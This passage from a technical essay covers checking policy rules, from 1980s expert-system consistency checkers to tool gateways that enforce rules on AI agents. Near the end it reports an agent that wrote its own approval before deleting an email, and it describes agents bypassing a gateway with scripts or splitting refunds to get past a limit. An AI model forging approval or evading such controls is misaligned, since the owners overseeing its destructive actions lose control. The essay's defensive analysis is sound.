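Engineers can use the same damaged rules to test whether a boundary policy is strict enough. If the archive's boundary covers only legal holds, the loss of the approval clause will not violate it. *Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Hu, 2007) addresses the wider problem of judging the properties engineers use to verify a policy.

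### Gaps and conflicts between rules

Some checks look for rules that are inconsistent with each other, so they need neither an earlier version of the rules nor a set of tests. Developers of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, were using such checks by the early 1980s. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker built for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford on cancer treatment.

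Their program grouped the rules that determined the same value, such as the dose of a drug, and listed every combination of the conditions those rules used. It then looked for four problems:

- conflict, where two rules apply to the same case and give different results
- redundancy, where two rules apply to the same case and give the same result
- subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions
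- missing rules, where no rule covers a combination

In one example, seven rules set the dose of a chemotherapy drug according to three conditions with two values each. Of the eight possible combinations, one had conflicting rules, one had redundant rules and two had no rule.

A subsumption check can reveal that a rule has lost a clause. Suppose the archive has separate deletion rules for two departments, and a technician copies one department's rule to the other but leaves out the hold clause and the department's name. The new rule applies to both departments and subsumes the original, which differs only in having extra conditions, so the checker would flag the pair. But if the archive had only one rule and it lost its hold clause, the checker would have no other rule to compare it with.

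An earlier program, TEIRESIAS, recorded which conditions usually appeared in rules that reached the same kind of conclusion. When a new rule lacked one of these conditions, the program suggested adding it. If 19 of 20 deletion rules mentioned legal holds, this method would flag the twentieth.

Later checkers covered more faults. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, which also finds circular rules and "dead-end" clauses, conditions whose values no input or other rule can supply. A misspelt field name can create a dead-end clause. If a rule tests for "leagl hold" but no message has that field, the condition "not under leagl hold" might always be true, and the clause would give no protection. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) report using CHECK on a wide variety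 of rule sets.

These programs can only suggest errors. An overlap between two rules may be deliberate, and a combination with no rule may never occur. Suwa and colleagues therefore had an expert judge each problem. They report that their checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked, but they do not say how many it found or how many of its warnings were false.

### Incomplete specifications and translation errors

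Each of these methods compares a rule with something else, which can itself be incomplete. A solver, like a hash, can't detect a clause that was missing from the approved rule. A boundary that forbids deleting held messages doesn't cover moving them to a folder that another program empties every night.

Even a familiar property needs an exact definition. Zelkova checks whether a policy makes a resource public. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that "public" partly depends on whether the policy allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. Somebody has to choose that number, and the solver can't check whether the choice is sensible.

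The facts a rule relies on can also be wrong. A solver can prove that the agent never deletes a message marked as under hold, but not that the legal department has marked every message it should.

People usually state rules in ordinary language, so a person or program has to translate them into logic before a solver can check them. Errors can easily occur in translation, as in AWS's refund example, where "$500 or less" became "less than 500". A solver could find this error by comparing the policy with a second translation, and would return a refund of exactly $500 as the counterexample. But two language models may well make the same mistake, as the experiments on voting suggest.

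The owner of a rule can check a translation without reading code by judging concrete cases. For example, the owner might be asked whether the agent may delete an approved, 400-day-old message that is under legal hold. The questions have to come from the owner's original wording, because a program using a translation that omitted the hold clause would have no basis for generating a question about holds.

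### Rules stored in network weights

No solver can compare two versions of a rule that a language model has learned, because the rule isn't a separate formula. A tester can only observe what the model does, but choosing test cases for each clause is still much better than choosing them at random. Suppose an agent that has lost its hold clause deletes held messages 38 per cent of the time, the violation rate in Chen's experiments with missing rules. Seven tests with old, approved messages under hold would have a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the fault. Random testing would need about 1,580 messages for the same chance.

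However, four tests can't establish that a rule learned by a neural network is intact. They are enough for an explicit rule because the program that evaluates it treats all messages with the same three values alike. A neural network may respect a hold in a message's label but ignore one mentioned in an attached letter. Testers therefore need many examples of each case, with varied wording and situations, and even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about untested cases.

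### Enforcement outside the model

Developers can avoid relying on the model's version of a rule by putting an explicit copy in a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the archive agent tries to delete a message, the gateway looks up the message's age, approval and hold status, evaluates the rule, and passes the command on or blocks it. The result is the same whether the agent lost the hold clause through a bit flip, a training error or a bad summary.

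AWS sells such a gateway for AI agents. It announced a preview in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and made the service generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway checks each request to use a tool against Cedar policies stored outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent. Teams can also write rules in ordinary language, which the service converts to Cedar. The announcement gives no error rate for this conversion, so a team would be wise to test every clause of the result.

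The gateway's policy can be damaged too, but it is an explicit rule, so engineers can hash it, compare it with an earlier version and test each clause. None of this helps with actions that bypass the gateway. If the agent can run its own scripts on the mail server, it may be able to delete messages without calling the delete tool. A gateway that checks only tool requests also can't control what the agent tells a user in an ordinary reply, and it can't enforce an instruction such as "be tactful" unless somebody turns it into a precise condition.

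A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. AWS's refund policy limits each refund to less than $500, so an agent could pay John $400 three times. To prevent this, the gateway would need to know how much John has already received, and the policy would have to limit the total.

The gateway also needs a reliable source for the facts it checks. In one of the inbox experiments, an agent wrote its own statement of approval before deleting an email. If the delete command had an approval field that the agent could fill in, the gateway would accept the agent's statement as the owner's approval. The approval has to come from a record that the owner can change and the agent can't.
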